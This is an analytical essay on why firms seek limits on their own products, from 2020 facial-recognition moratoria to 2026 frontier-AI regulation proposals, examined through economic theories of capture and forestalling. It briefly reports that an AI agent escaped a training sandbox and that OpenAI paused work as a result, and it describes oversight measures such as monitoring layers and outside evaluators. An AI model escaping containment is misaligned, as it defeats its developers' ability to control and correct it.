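# Why technology firms ask for restrictions on their own products, and what it signals

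## What technology firms have asked for

Technology firms sometimes ask governments to restrict their products, and sometimes promise to impose restrictions themselves. Two examples came six years apart. One concerned facial recognition software, which identifies people by comparing an image of a face with stored pictures, and the other concerned the most capable AI systems.

On Monday 8 June 2020, two weeks after George Floyd died under the knee of a Minneapolis police officer, IBM told members of Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. On Wednesday Amazon barred police from using its Rekognition software for a year. On Thursday Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until a national law governed it. *Tech Companies Pull Back on Face Surveillance* (2020), a notice from EPIC, a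 privacy group that campaigns for a ban, lists all three announcements. Protests over police racism were taking place across the US that week, and researchers had already criticised the software for making more mistakes with women and people of colour (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*).

The second episode involved frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models. According to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind spoke within hours of each other on 30 November 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic outlined a law and suggested that the government should have the power to block the training or release of a model. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's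 call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

None of this was unexpected. Constantin (2026) notes in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan for regulation by July. In September, within nine hours by Berkowitz's (2026) count in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace of development. OpenAI had called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems even earlier, in *Governance of superintelligence*.

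Technology firms' requests for restrictions on their own products need explaining, partly because most businesses fight limits on what they may sell. Limits cost money to obey and rule out things the firm might later want to do. More importantly, a firm that thinks its product does harm can withdraw it without a law, as IBM did. If a firm keeps building the product and asks for a law, the law presumably offers it something that stopping would not. The most obvious possibility is that a law binds other firms too. A firm might want that because the others are dangerous or because they are competitors, and much of the dispute about these requests is over which reason applies.

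Firms' promises to restrict themselves are puzzling for the same reason, though less so. Smith said in June 2020 that Microsoft did not, at that time, sell facial recognition to US police departments. Microsoft could have kept to this without telling anyone, but it made a public announcement and attached a condition.

### Four kinds of act

The firms made four kinds of announcement, all of which could loosely be called "calls for regulation". They differ in whose conduct has to change and in what would end the restriction.

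The first is to ask for a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, does this about as explicitly as a chief executive can. He wants legislation built on five principles:

- risk assessments that developers must carry out;
- testing and auditing;
- embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors who work inside a laboratory with access like that of employees;
- a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build their own successors;
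- pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up.

VandeHei and Allen describe the speed limit as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a laboratory may use a new model to develop the next one. Amodei calls a pause in development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not develop the technology first and that its benefits are large.

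A request of this kind restrains no one, including the firm that makes it, until a legislature acts. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that American legislation had largely stalled, with President Trump dismissing calls for regulation, but that Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and their leaders wanted a bill. Amodei published his outline as a law was becoming more likely. That timing would suit someone who wanted the law to pass, but also someone who expected a law anyway and wanted to influence what went into it.

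In 2020 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell facial recognition to police "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights". The pledge applied at once, although Microsoft was not selling the technology to police anyway, and it stays in force until Congress legislates. If Congress passes a weak law, somebody has to decide whether it is "grounded in human rights", and Smith named no one but Microsoft who might. The firm also had a hand in writing the rules. Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, responded that Microsoft should drop its efforts in several states to pass bills that would, in his view, "legitimize and expand" police use of the technology. A state law would not have met Microsoft's condition of a national one, but Cagle's complaint shows why it matters which law a firm has in mind when it says it is waiting for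 one.

Amazon made a similar promise, but it was for one year and did not depend on a new law. DW's *Amazon bans police use of facial recognition tech* (2020) quotes the company's hope that the moratorium "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules". Amazon could have ended the moratorium after a year without breaking its promise, even if Congress had done nothing. It also kept the software available to organisations that look for missing or sexually exploited children.

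IBM announced its exit from the facial recognition business without attaching conditions. The letter from its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, set no date for a return and named no law that would bring one about. Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, called the withdrawal the boldest such move yet by a big technology firm. Krishna asked only for a "national dialogue" on whether and how police should use the technology, a phrase that ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* quotes from the letter. However, the words "general purpose" in IBM's promise leave room for software with a narrower use, and anyone who wants to check the promise must first work out what they cover.

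Frontier laboratories make unconditional pledges too. Amodei writes that Anthropic committed "voluntarily and unilaterally" to take in embedded evaluators, and has since begun working with some. The company also already follows a 14-day version of the speed limit it wants in law, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The legal limit would be 60 to 90 days. The difference could mean either that a firm can wait two weeks by itself but two or three months only if its competitors wait as well, or that it is comfortable asking for more than it is willing to do.

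The laboratories' best-known pledges are safety frameworks, a form that pledges on facial recognition never took. A safety framework is a laboratory's published policy stating which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. For example, if tests show that a new model could give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, the framework might require the laboratory to tighten its security and add filters that block such requests before it releases the model. In the basic arrangement, the same company writes the policy, runs the tests and interprets the results, which is why there is interest in outside auditors and embedded evaluators.

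Finally, firms have signed a joint accord with a government. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or founders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models are to set up: monitoring of a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that hears from the other three layers.

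The accord creates no legal duty. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, described its commitments as "voluntary on behalf of the industry", and that Trump called it "morally binding". Rivals make the same promises on the same day, so no signatory need fear being the only careful one, as it might after a lone pledge. That reassurance depends on how much each firm trusts the others. Trump expected the companies to police each other.

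The signatories also left open whether a law should follow. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the text: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Trump spoke as if self-policing were the whole plan. At the same event, Amodei said the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion". Such an accord can serve as a first draft of regulation or as a replacement for it, and it is not clear that the signatories agreed on which this one was.

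OpenAI's proposal of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, does not fit neatly into any of the four kinds. Altman and Brockman treat the belief that people should stay in control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to humans. Laboratories would agree on a series of capability thresholds and would have to show that they had enough safeguards before crossing each one. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should sit, who would check that laboratories obeyed it, or what would happen to one that did not. As it stands, the proposal is mostly a request to competitors, though it could lead to a law or an accord,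 or to nothing.

Firms also take more than one kind of action. In under three months, Anthropic asked for a law, made its own pledges and signed the accord. It could fully keep its pledges and still lobby against the bill that Congress eventually drafts, or break them and support the bill, so each action has to be judged separately.

### What an act can signal

People outside a firm care about such announcements mainly for what they reveal about it. Unlike outsiders, the firm knows how dangerous its product is, how much a restriction would hurt it, and what it plans to do next. An act is a signal when outsiders can infer one of these facts from it.

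Amazon did not say why it paused police use of its facial recognition software, Rekognition, when it did, according to *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* (Pisani, 2020). The protests were an obvious reason, but outsiders had to guess how well Rekognition worked and how much its police customers were worth to Amazon, both of which the company knew. The gap between what companies and outsiders know is wider in frontier AI, because the most capable models may be unreleased. VandeHei and Allen relay a report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be released safely, which hardly anyone outside the companies can check by trying the models.

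How much an act reveals about a firm's worries depends on whether a firm without them would have done the same. Microsoft's pledge, for example, is decent evidence about what the company would sell but rather poor evidence about its motives. A company deeply troubled by police use of facial recognition might well have made the pledge, but so might one with no such qualms and no police customers to lose, in a week when two competitors had just made headlines.

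In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". An unworried firm would be much more reluctant to do that, so the pause is stronger evidence of concern than a memo would be. How much stronger is hard to judge, because the description of the cost is OpenAI's own and a firm might halt work after an escape simply to find out how the agent got out. Anthropic's six-week delay in starting to train its next model, which Amodei disclosed in his November essay, raises the same difficulty. Six weeks sounds like a large sacrifice, but only Anthropic knows what else was holding the model up.

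There is a further complication, which is that looking careful can pay. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had drawn them, and says that those companies then became much more interested in the practice. He offers this as the way good conduct spreads through an industry, and he may be right. But if caution attracts talented staff, a firm that cares only about hiring has a reason to adopt it too, and outsiders can no longer read concern straight off the practice. (They may not mind. An audit that catches a dangerous fault is useful whatever the motive for commissioning it.)

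### Three explanations

Critics of these requests often say that the firm wants to burden its rivals, because a rule that raises a company's costs can still leave it better off if it raises competitors' costs more. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, made this charge against Amodei's plan, calling it "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that startups cannot.

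Another suspicion is that the firm expects a strict law and offers a modest limit of its own so that legislators feel less need to impose a harsher one.

Alternatively, the firm may sincerely want restrictions but be unable to adopt them alone, because a firm that holds back loses ground to less careful competitors and prevents very little. Smith warned in 2020 against responsible companies ceding the market to those "not prepared to take a stance", and OpenAI argued in 2026 that cautious laboratories fall behind without shared rules.

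These explanations can all be true at once. A law requiring independent audits of every new model might catch real dangers, burden a startup more than Anthropic, and persuade Congress that it need not consider anything harsher. An executive could welcome it for all three reasons. Karpf, a critic of Amodei, allows in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's concern may be genuine, while observing that his company is winning the race he wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Motives can also differ within a firm, which may announce its position on behalf of both a researcher who fears the next model and a lobbyist who edits the bill, even if the two have never discussed it.

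It is probably a mistake to look for a single true motive. When all of a firm's possible motives would lead it to do the same thing, its conduct cannot show which one it acted on. Its conduct is informative when those motives conflict, for instance when a rule would make the product safer but would hurt the firm that asked for it more than it would hurt anyone else.

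## The case that restrictions are sought to burden rivals

The suspicion that firms use regulation against their competitors is much older than the AI industry. Its best-known source is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

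American limits on oil imports cost buyers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, and Stigler reckoned that $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the refiners just as much. He argued that they had not asked for cash because every new refinery would have claimed a share. He concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control who may enter it. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in any new long-distance carriers since 1938.

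Stigler also tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Across the 48 states, limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railway journeys were long (so that trucks threatened the railways less) and where the roads were good. The first two patterns suggest lobbying, but a legislator who only wanted to protect the roads would also have allowed heavier loads on good ones, so even Stigler's own test shows both private and public reasons for the limits.

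Stigler's thesis is about industries, and people who cite it against large firms tend to overlook what he wrote about small ones. He thought small firms had more influence in politics than in the market. The smallest refiners, for example, received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest received 3.8%. His famous line has not held up well as a generalisation, and a critic writing in ProMarket uses it as the prime example of Stigler overclaiming. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a milder version, defended by the economist Sam Peltzman, in which a rule can do good on balance and still burden small firms most. Drug companies must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, which an established company can afford more easily than a small innovator, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks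 to close or sell up.

### How a firm can gain from a rule that costs it money

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) is the standard reference for the claim that a large firm can profit by raising costs across its industry, including its own. Antitrust law had concentrated on predatory pricing, where a firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. Salop and Scheffman argued that raising competitors' costs is a better strategy because it is profitable immediately and works even if the competitors stay in business. They list several ways to do it, including an industry-wide wage agreement that hurts firms with many workers more than firms with many machines. They also note that a compulsory product standard can shut out rivals while being "virtually costless to the predator".

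A small example shows how this works. Suppose that two firms sell the same product, that the price in dollars is 100 minus the total number of units they sell, and that each unit costs either firm $10 to make. Each firm chooses how much to sell, taking the other's sales as given. A firm with unit cost *c*, facing a rival with unit cost *d*, will then sell (100 − 2*c* + *d*)/3 units, and its profit will be the square of that number. Now a rule arrives that adds $2 to the large firm's unit cost and $20 to the small firm's. (They start out equal in this market, but the large firm has other businesses and a legal department.)

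| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Large firm's unit cost | $10 | $12 |
| Small firm's unit cost | $10 | $30 |
| Large firm's sales | 30 | 35.3 |
| Small firm's sales | 30 | 17.3 |
| Price | $40 | $47.3 |
| Large firm's profit | $900 | about $1,248 |
| Small firm's profit | $900 | about $300 |

Under this rule, the large firm pays more to make each unit but earns 39% more. It would make sense for the firm to ask for the rule, and even to spend a few hundred dollars lobbying for it.

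In the formula, a firm's own cost counts twice and its rival's counts once, so the firm gains only if the rule raises the rival's cost by more than twice as much as its own. If the rule had added $2 to both firms' costs, each would have earned about $860, less than before. A firm whose costs would rise only slightly less than its rival's should therefore oppose the rule.

The two firms and their customers lose about $664 between them, so the rule is worth having if it prevents more than $664 of harm to other people. The large firm would want the rule whether or not it prevented that much harm.

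Testing, audits and paperwork often work differently, because their cost depends little on how much a firm sells. If complying with a law costs $10 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it and a startup with $20 million spends half. This is the version of the argument that people usually have in mind when they talk about AI. However, a fixed cost does not change what it costs to serve one more customer, so it leaves prices and market shares alone unless it drives somebody out or keeps somebody from entering. If all its competitors survive, the large company has simply lost $10 million. (Theorists have mostly studied variable costs, as Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*.)

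But keeping a competitor out can be very profitable. Suppose that in the same market, one firm is established and another must spend $800 to enter. The newcomer would earn $900, so it enters. If a rule then charges every seller a flat $150, the newcomer would lose $50 by entering, so it stays out. The established firm, now alone, sells 45 units at $55 and makes a profit of $1,875 after the charge, about twice what it would have made with a competitor. So a firm that asks for rules with high fixed costs is more likely to be aiming at startups than at established rivals.

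A firm still has to get such a rule through a legislature, which is unlikely to pass it just to make the firm richer. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, explains how such rules pass. Yandle had joined a US government agency in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach the regulators about costs. He met industry representatives who were afraid that he might get rid of expensive rules. The title refers to laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws closed their competitors one day a week.

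The arrangement can work even if the Baptists are sincere and correct. They supply a reason that politicians can give in public, while better-organised interests supply resources that help politicians get elected. Honest campaigners' support for a restriction is therefore no evidence that a firm backing it shares their concern, nor is the firm's profit evidence that the campaigners are wrong. The analogy fits AI awkwardly in one respect, because the laboratories employ many of the people who raise the alarm, so the two groups overlap more than bootleggers and Baptists did.

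### Keeping a pledge in order to get a law

A firm that restrains itself at its own expense, before any law exists, may still be trying to burden its competitors. In *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008), a firm overcomplies, or does more than the law requires, so that the government will impose the same restraint on a rival.

The model has two firms and two periods. Either firm can use a dirty technology or a clean one. The clean one costs more, and it costs firm 2 more than firm 1. The government would like to require the clean technology if it is cheap enough, but only the firms know its cost. Given what it knows at the start, the government would rather not require it. In the first period, firm 1 decides whether to adopt the clean technology voluntarily. The government revises its estimate of the cost based on firm 1's choice, then decides whether to make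 both firms use the clean technology in the second period.

Firm 1 wants the requirement whether the technology is cheap or expensive, so it would announce that compliance is easy in either case, and the government would have no reason to believe it. Such an announcement is cheap talk, a statement that costs the speaker the same whether or not it is true. Adopting the technology, however, costs the firm more when the technology is expensive.

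If firm 1 cares little about second-period profits, it does not overcomply. If it cares somewhat more, it overcomplies only when the technology is cheap, and the government correctly infers this and regulates. If it cares a great deal, it sometimes overcomplies even when the technology is expensive, and the government may then impose a rule that does more harm than good. In one of Denicolò's numerical examples, this can happen once second-period profits count for more than 1.65 times as much as first-period profits. Firm 1 gains in that example only if the rule raises its rival's cost by more than twice as much as its own, the same condition as in the two-firm market above.

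Denicolò admits that the conditions are restrictive, but gives the oil company Arco as an example that meets them. Arco developed a cleaner petrol in the 1980s and asked California to base its new fuel standards on it. The standards were expensive to meet, and the industry's trade association opposed them, while Arco, the largest firm, supported them. A later study found that the market became more concentrated, as one would expect if smaller refiners struggled.

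Anthropic's conduct follows the same pattern. With its 14-day wait and embedded evaluators, it already does some of what it wants a law to require of everyone. In Denicolò's terms, this is good evidence that Anthropic can afford the rules. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic is worried about its models, and legislators can learn little from it about what a company a hundredth of Anthropic's size could afford.

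### Firms that lobbied for climate rules

Models like these show only that the motive could exist. The most careful test of whether real firms act on it is Amanda Kennard's *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), which studies companies that supported the American Clean Energy and Security Act. This 2009 bill would have capped carbon emissions and let firms trade emission permits. It passed the House of Representatives but stalled in the Senate.

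Kennard began with 8,216 listed American firms in 276 industries and counted a firm as a supporter if it disclosed lobbying and backed the bill in public. She estimated how much the bill would cost each firm's competitors from how heavily power stations near them relied on coal and, as a second measure, whether there were coal reserves nearby. Gaps in the data reduced the two main analyses to 2,722 and 531 observations. On either measure, a firm whose competitors were one standard deviation more exposed than average was about 70% more likely to lobby for the bill than the typical firm.

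Few firms lobbied for the bill, so 70% more is still a small number, and Kennard describes the estimates as purely correlational. A firm's own location made little difference to whether it supported the bill. If firms had supported it only because it was cheap for them, one would expect their own exposure to coal to matter at least as much as their competitors'. Location is a crude measure of cost, however. Alcoa, an aluminium producer that supported the bill, had secured hydroelectric power for nearly 70% of its smelting through long-term contracts. Its competitor Noranda, which relied on a utility that burned almost nothing but coal, threatened to move to Mexico if the bill became law.

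Xcel Energy, a Colorado utility, is a clearer case because it changed its mind. It opposed a state requirement for renewable energy in 2004, then discovered that the requirement hurt its competitors' older plants much more than its own. It gained customers, and in 2007 it joined the campaign for a stricter version. The company's new view of its own interests explains this reversal better than any change in the climate over those three years. Vormedal and Meckling (2023) argue in *How foes become allies* that companies regularly change sides in this way over several rounds of climate policymaking, and that researchers have paid too little attention to it.

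Firms still mostly lobby against restrictions, as one would expect. Leippold, Sautner and Yu (2024) estimate that firms spend an average of $295,921 a year lobbying against climate policy and $164,991 for it.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

The most often cited case is the chemical company DuPont, which came to support limits on one of its best-known products, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). CFCs cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. In 1974, two chemists proposed that the chlorine in them was destroying the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the world's largest producer with nearly a quarter of global capacity, resisted regulation for the next twelve years. In September 1986, it called for an international agreement to limit emissions, and governments signed one, the Montreal Protocol, a year later. In March 1988, DuPont announced that it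 would stop making CFCs altogether (INSEAD, *DuPont's Choice*, 2026).

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) makes the commercial case in detail. The American phase-out of CFC aerosols in the 1970s had left producers with too many factories, and the real price of CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. They were also difficult to make, which would keep smaller competitors away. But nobody would buy them while CFCs were available, so governments had to create the market. DuPont came close to saying this in its 1986 statement, where it complained that neither the market nor regulation had provided "the needed incentives" to commercialise alternatives. Many years later, one of its managers was quoted in *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, as saying that a firm in this industry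 makes its money "at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

DuPont also had a scientific reason to support limits on CFCs, according to Maxwell and Briscoe. In June 1986 two of its scientists modelled what would happen if CFC production kept growing. Almost every scenario showed significant damage to the ozone layer, so they advised capping production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed. The company's public statement in September gave much the same reason, saying that current emissions posed no immediate danger but that nobody could specify a safe rate of growth.

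Much of the argument since has been about how far along the substitutes were. In *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), Edward Parson, who has studied the negotiations, told Grist that the idea that alternatives were ready is simply wrong. He says the companies believed any substitute would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and need ten years of research. *Lost in Ozone Again* (2011), a reply on the blog In It for the Gold, points out that in 1980 DuPont had patented a process for making the leading substitute, and that it applied for more than twenty further patents around the time of the Montreal Protocol. DuPont's own 1986 estimate falls between these positions. The company thought it could sell alternatives in quantity within about five years if the incentives were there.

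The patents show that DuPont had a head start, but not that it would have ignored its scientists without one. In 1986 its product was barely profitable, it had promising replacements, its own modellers had given it bad news, and its officials thought strict American rules were coming anyway. Each of these was a reason to support a limit, so we cannot tell from the decision which of them mattered.

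DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes for CFCs in the early 1980s, but its motive is unclear. *Du Pont*, a hostile Greenpeace account, says the company stopped because it knew the Reagan administration would not press it. Official estimates of ozone loss had also just fallen from above 10% to between 2% and 4%, so a company that followed the science might have stopped then too.

It is also unclear how far DuPont's gain came at its rivals' expense. European producers suspected that DuPont had changed its position because of a secret technical breakthrough, and they accepted limits reluctantly. Maxwell and Briscoe nevertheless conclude that the Europeans shared DuPont's long-term interest in replacing a cheap commodity with expensive specialities. If so, the episode is closer to Stigler's account, in which an industry acquires a rule for its own benefit, than to a case of one firm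 handicapping another.

Whatever DuPont's motives were, the Montreal Protocol has ended 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting substances, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). Regulatory capture means regulation that serves an industry at the public's expense, and the Protocol did not come at the public's expense. People who accuse a firm of raising its rivals' costs often treat that as the same thing as regulatory capture.

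### Meta and the app stores

Sometimes a firm asks for a law that would place most of the burden on other firms. Since 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has argued that app stores should check the ages of young users and get a parent's approval before letting them download an app. Apple and Google run the two main app stores. Utah passed a law like this in March 2025, and Texas followed two months later.

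In the two-firm example, the large firm accepted a $2 cost to impose a $20 cost on its rival. Meta might pay almost nothing under such a law, and could even save money if it no longer had to check its users' ages itself. Google, whose YouTube competes with Instagram for teenagers' attention, would have to build and run the age checks and take responsibility for their failures.

*A Risk-Based Theory of Regulation and Regulatory Capture* (2024), from the free-market think tank AEI, argues that Meta probably supports federal legislation on children's apps more to reduce its legal risk than to harm competitors, because a single national law is easier to obey than many state laws and leads to fewer lawsuits. This may well explain why Meta wants a federal law, but not why the law should put the duty to verify ages on app stores, since a uniform duty on social networks would be just as predictable.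 Meta's public argument, which is reasonable but also serves its interests, is that parents would rather verify a child's age once per phone than once per app.

### The charge against the AI laboratories

When David Sacks, the White House adviser, accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, he argued that a company's ability to bear fixed costs depends on more than its size. VandeHei and Allen quote him in December 2026 as saying that large laboratories can bear these costs especially well because each sells "a single model family". He wrote that the same approach does not work "at all for the long tail of small custom models" that businesses are adopting.

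The point about custom models makes his case stronger than the usual complaint on behalf of startups. A bank might adapt one small model to sort its post and another to detect fraud. If the law required a separate audit for each, the bank's audit costs would rise with the number of models, while a laboratory that sold one family of models to millions of customers would pay for a handful of audits.

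*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he had made a different accusation in September, when he told the laboratories to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also objected to any approval process that would supersede product liability, the law that makes a company pay for harm its products cause. A laboratory could benefit from being shielded from liability even if the process did not burden its competitors.

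Unlike a rule that raises rivals' costs, a cartel benefits the rival firms that join it, at their customers' expense. Before the rule, the two firms in the example sold 30 units each and earned $900. If they agreed to sell only 22.5 each, the price would rise to $55 and both would earn $1,012.50. Laboratories that agreed to pace development would be limiting how fast they improve their products, not how much they sell, but the effect would be somewhat similar, because each could sell its current model for longer without fear that a better one would replace it. But asking for an antitrust exemption is not clear evidence of this motive. Laboratories that wanted to slow down purely for safety might need the same exemption, because antitrust law can treat an agreement between competitors as suspect whatever its purpose.

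The accusation that the laboratories want to burden rivals also depends on which rivals are meant. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are one another's closest competitors, and a law that raised all their costs about equally would leave each of them poorer, as in the example where both firms' costs rose by $2. The targets would have to be smaller companies, developers of downloadable models, or foreign laboratories. Foreign laboratories are hard to burden through domestic law. Kennard extends her model to include a foreign firm that the law does not cover, and finds that a domestic firm then gains only if the law raises its domestic rival's costs by more than three times as much as its own. An American law would therefore be a poor way for American laboratories to make money unless it also covered the models that Chinese developers sold in America.

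Defenders of regulation reply that a law can exempt startups by applying only to developers above a certain revenue, or to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, uses both thresholds and reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI's earlier *Governance of superintelligence* asked that companies and open-source projects be free to develop models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits. A firm that mainly wanted to crush startups would be unlikely to ask for such an exemption.

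It is less certain whether the proposals of November 2026 would spare small developers. OpenAI's would, more or less by design, because its limits apply as a laboratory crosses successive capability thresholds, which a small custom model would never reach. Amodei's speed limit on using each new model to build the next would also have little effect on a company that only adapts other people's models. Sacks's objection has most force against Amodei's risk assessments and audits. VandeHei and Allen mention no exemption in their summary of the plan, but the summary is short and could easily have left one out. A list of principles also leaves much for whoever drafts the bill to decide, including whether a bank that customises a model counts as its developer.

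Exemptions only partly answer the argument. A startup with $20 million in revenue is little threat to a frontier laboratory, but a company that has just passed $500 million might be. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that company pays 2% of its revenue, while a laboratory with $20 billion pays 0.05%. This is more a nuisance than a barrier, but it falls on a firm the laboratory would want to burden. A separate problem with thresholds based on computation is that developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less of it.

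VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, particularly those that anyone can download and alter until few safeguards remain. Exempting more small models from a law weakens Sacks's objection but leaves more of this danger unregulated. A laboratory that opposed an exemption for downloadable models might be protecting the public or its market share, and it could make the same arguments in either case.

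## The case that pledges are made to avoid stricter laws

Some firms restrict themselves to avoid a law, unlike firms that seek one to burden their rivals. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, quote the technical director of an American appliance makers' association, who thought that "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government".

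Forestalling means adopting a modest voluntary limit to make a stricter law less likely. Economists usually call it preemption, which is confusing because American lawyers use that word for a federal law overriding state laws. It is not obvious why forestalling should work, since people who want a strict limit have no clear reason to accept a modest one.

### Why a small concession can be enough

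Maxwell and colleagues answer that getting a law passed takes time, effort and money. People who live near a chemical plant have to find out what it emits and whether that is harmful, find others who object, agree on what to ask for, and lobby against a company that already employs lobbyists. If a law would be worth 100 to them and getting it would take 30 worth of time, effort and money, they should settle for anything worth more than 70.

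Their model has three stages. First, firms choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Second, citizens see what the firms have done and decide whether to organise. If they do, both sides lobby, and the government sets a standard that reflects the pressure from each. Third, the firms make and sell their products under whatever limits result.

How much the firms offer depends on how hard it is for citizens to organise. If it is extremely hard, the firms face no threat of a law and offer nothing. As it gets easier, they have to offer more. But if it becomes very easy, offering enough to stop citizens from pushing for a law may cost more than fighting them, and the firms may go back to offering nothing. Maxwell and colleagues therefore conclude that a government that pays for consumer advocates could leave consumers worse off.

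Maxwell and colleagues assume in their model that a firm cannot reverse its restraint, and they note that restraint would have no strategic effect if the firm could. The assumption is reasonable for a factory that has installed cleaner equipment, but less so for technology firms, which can usually end a pause or rewrite a safety framework whenever they like. If these firms' pledges still discourage legislation, people must be trusting them more than the citizens in the model would.

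Each firm would also prefer to leave the restraint to others, since all of them benefit if a law is avoided. Firms can therefore forestall more laws if they coordinate, and Maxwell and colleagues argue that antitrust authorities should generally let them. So an antitrust exemption for AI laboratories could also help them agree on the smallest pledge that would keep Congress from legislating.

### When the public loses and when it gains

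Suppose a strict law would cost a firm 50 and has a 40% chance of passing. The firm can make a pledge that costs 8 and reduces this chance to 20%. The law would be worth 100 to the public, and the pledge 10. The firm pays for the pledge whether or not the law passes. If the law passes, the pledge adds nothing, so the public gets 100 in total.

| | Without the pledge | With the pledge |
|---|---|---|
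| Chance that the law passes | 40% | 20% |
| Cost of the pledge to the firm | 0 | 8 |
| Expected cost of the law to the firm | 20 | 10 |
| **Firm's total expected cost** | **20** | **18** |
| Expected public benefit from the law | 40 | 20 |
| Expected public benefit from the pledge | 0 | 8 |
| **Total expected public benefit** | **40** | **28** |

The firm saves 2 and the public loses 12. The firm comes out ahead if the pledge lowers the law's chances of passing by more than 16 percentage points, because the pledge's cost of 8 is 16% of the law's cost of 50. The pledge's public benefit matters to the firm only to the extent that it impresses people. The public would break even if the pledge were worth 25 to it.

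Maxwell and colleagues nevertheless prove that, under certain conditions, the public gains whenever forestalling succeeds. The table leaves out the cost of campaigning for the law. Suppose campaigners must spend 15 to raise the law's chance of passing from 20% to 40%, and they give up after the pledge. The public's net benefit is then 25 without the pledge and 28 with it.

The proof is more general than this. In the model, a pledge makes citizens better off if they decide to lobby for a law. The firm has already cut some pollution, so adding a law produces a larger total cut than a law alone would have, and citizens spend less on lobbying to get it. If they still choose not to lobby, then not lobbying must be at least as good for them as lobbying after the pledge, and therefore better than lobbying would have been without one.

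The argument fails if the pledge makes the law much harder to pass. A legislator who hears about the pledge might conclude that someone has dealt with the problem, even though the people it affects have not changed their minds. In the table, the pledge halves the law's chances, a larger drop than the proof allows. So it matters whether a pledge works by satisfying people who understand what it is worth or by distracting people who do not.

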